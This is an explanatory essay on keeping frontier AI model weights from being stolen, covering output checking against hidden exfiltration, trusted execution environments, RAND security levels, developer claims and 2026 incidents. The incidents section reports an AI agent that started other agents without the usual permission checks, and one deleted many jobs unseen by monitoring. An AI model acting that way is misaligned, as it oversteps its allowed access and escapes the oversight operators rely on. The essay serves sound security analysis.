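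Rinberg and colleagues measured how much of a model's output an intruder could use to smuggle out weights undetected. They tested open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts. For the largest model, the intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. In their example, a theft that would otherwise take one day takes more than 200 days. A thief whose own models are eight months behind would then save about two weeks by stealing the weights.

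The 200-fold figure is a calculated limit that has not been tested against a real attack. Rinberg and colleagues expect actual leakage to be lower, but note that an attacker might find prompts that leave a larger number of plausible choices. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. For 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean five false alarms per answer, and the lower rate one in every 20 answers.

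Checking is practical because a computer can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it token by token. The developer can also check just a random sample. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding at least 100, which would be much harder to dismiss as false alarms, the developer would have to check 12,460 messages.

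All of this assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, alter the records, predict which messages the server will check or choose the seeds. It also assumes that the intruder has no other way to get data out. Checking answers does not prevent theft through a backup, an engineer's laptop or a portable drive.

### Encryption and trusted execution environments

Encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel between computers, but an intruder with full control of an ordinary server can read the decrypted weights from memory.

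A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip sends a separate key server a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. The server checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the developer has approved that software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, and only the model's answers come out. An intruder who copies the file from a disk gets the encrypted version, and if an intruder alters the software to leak the weights, the altered software should fail the check.

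RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but it was not yet ready for commercial use. By July 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues, the major cloud providers and chip makers offered hardware for it, and Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it in production. Most of this work covers inference. Training systems have had less attention, although they handle equally sensitive files.

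Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The components include drivers and the operating system, which are large and change often. If a system had 40 components, each with an independent 1 percent chance of having a flaw the attacker could use, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be 33 percent.

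Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model and can do almost nothing else. It would have no operating system to attack. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resistant to attacks by states would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. Rivals could still use distillation, which means training their own models on the protected model's answers.

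### Why nothing helps once a plain copy is out

A developer cannot rely on erasing stolen weights remotely, the way a company can erase a lost phone. The phone still runs the company's software and contacts its servers, but a thief chooses the software that runs the weights and has no reason to let its machines contact the developer.

Changing keys does not help either, because a thief with plain weights already has everything it wanted to read.

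Changing the encryption key helps if the thief has an encrypted copy of the weights but not yet the key. The developer can encrypt its own files with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one, so that nobody can steal it later. This works only if the developer discovers the theft before the thief gets the old key, which is a good reason to investigate the loss of an encrypted file as urgently as the loss of an unencrypted one.

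### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts protection for weights into five security levels according to the attackers each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year |
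| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

SL4 requires developers to enforce limits on output through hardware, use confidential computing (work inside trusted execution environments) and keep other devices away from the machines that hold weights. It also requires four independent layers of security, and SL5 requires eight. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, four layers would let through one attack in 16 and eight would let through one in 256. An attacker has to get through all of these layers, whereas a flaw in any one component of a trusted execution environment may be enough to compromise it.

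At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged this level impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The levels are experts' estimates of what would work, and the experts disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

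### What developers claim in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed claims considered here. In February 2026, it said it protects the weights of its more capable models against most attackers without state backing, including criminal groups and corporate spies. A second employee has to approve access to weights, staff computers run only approved software, and privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour.

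Anthropic did not claim to stop states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The exception for insiders is large because these employees are the best placed to steal a model. The claim therefore seems close to SL3 for outsiders but falls short of it for insiders.

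In a second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the most capable state attackers, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic has an obvious reason to describe its competitors as no safer than itself, but little reason to invent a weakness of its own. The report also lists the ten controls and includes caveats on six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls.

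Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI has called for extending trusted execution environments to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies them for its highest-risk models. These are plans and requirements, so they are weak evidence of how well either company protects its weights today.

Weights can also be no safer than the cloud companies that host them, as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues. The post also argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies but probably could not. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded in a note on the post. Whether or not Anthropic broke its promise, the security of its weights still depends on its hosts. In its August report, Anthropic said it expects protection to become harder as it adds computing from providers with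 uneven security.

### What recent intruders reached

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

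The OpenAI engineer arrested that month over a hidden recording device has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng (November 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights in that case either.

Neither case is good evidence that the weights were safe. Nobody has reported that Cathedral's agents or the engineer tried to reach them, so the protections around them may never have been tested. Cathedral's success shows that an intruder can get into a leading developer's office systems quickly, which makes the separation between those systems and the weights more important. At Fireworks AI, intruders did reach customers' unfinished weights.

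Fortune reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's August report also gives details of what was probably the same incident. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

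Another incident in the August report shows the risk of relying on detection. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automatic monitoring did not cover one employee, who gave an agent a loosely defined task on a group of highly sensitive computers. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs were gone, and someone quietly copying a file would not have left such an obvious sign.

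### What protection costs

Security slows research when people have to wait for approval, work on restricted machines or lose access. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict staff vetting can slow research and put off talented applicants.

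Some of these protections would also make the service worse for customers. At SL5, a developer puts security ahead of keeping its service running, so an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a serious fault. Strict limits on outgoing data make it harder to offer voice and video.

A protection that slows research by 10 percent loses the developer about 1.2 months of progress in a year. If a theft would bring a rival seven months closer, the protection is worth that delay when the theft it prevents would otherwise have had at least a 17 percent chance of happening that year, because 1.2 months is about 17 percent of seven. This rough calculation counts only the developer's lead over one rival. Including harm to the public, such as hacking with the stolen model, would justify a larger slowdown.

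Many useful measures cost much less than isolating a whole research programme and are better places to start. RAND thought developers could achieve most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including keeping weights on fewer systems and reducing the number of people with access. Checking a model's answers requires extra servers but little change to how researchers work. These measures would also make a later move to trusted hardware easier, by leaving fewer copies and exceptions to deal with.

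### Whether a company can stop a determined state

Critics of expensive security can argue that a determined state will get a model anyway. RAND and Anthropic both accept that companies cannot yet keep out the most capable states. A state can also recruit or plant an employee, and 1,000 GB fits on a drive small enough to hide. An insider who carries one out of the building avoids the egress limit.

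But a protection can be worth having even if the state eventually succeeds. The thief who is eight months behind would gain seven months from an immediate theft, and a four-month delay would remove more than half of that gain. Even the most capable states can give top priority to only a few operations, so they would have to put the weights of a developer at SL4 ahead of other targets to steal them. The same measures would keep out criminals, who are far more numerous.

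The objection is more convincing as an argument for government help. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share secret intelligence about threats with developers and pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. They also point out that no commercial testing team can fully imitate a top state's hackers. Without government testers, a developer that believed it had reached SL5 would have no good way to check.

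RAND estimated in 2024 that developing and installing the protections needed against the most capable states might take five years, or until 2029 if work had started immediately. Until those protections are ready, developers will have to protect new models with weaker ones.
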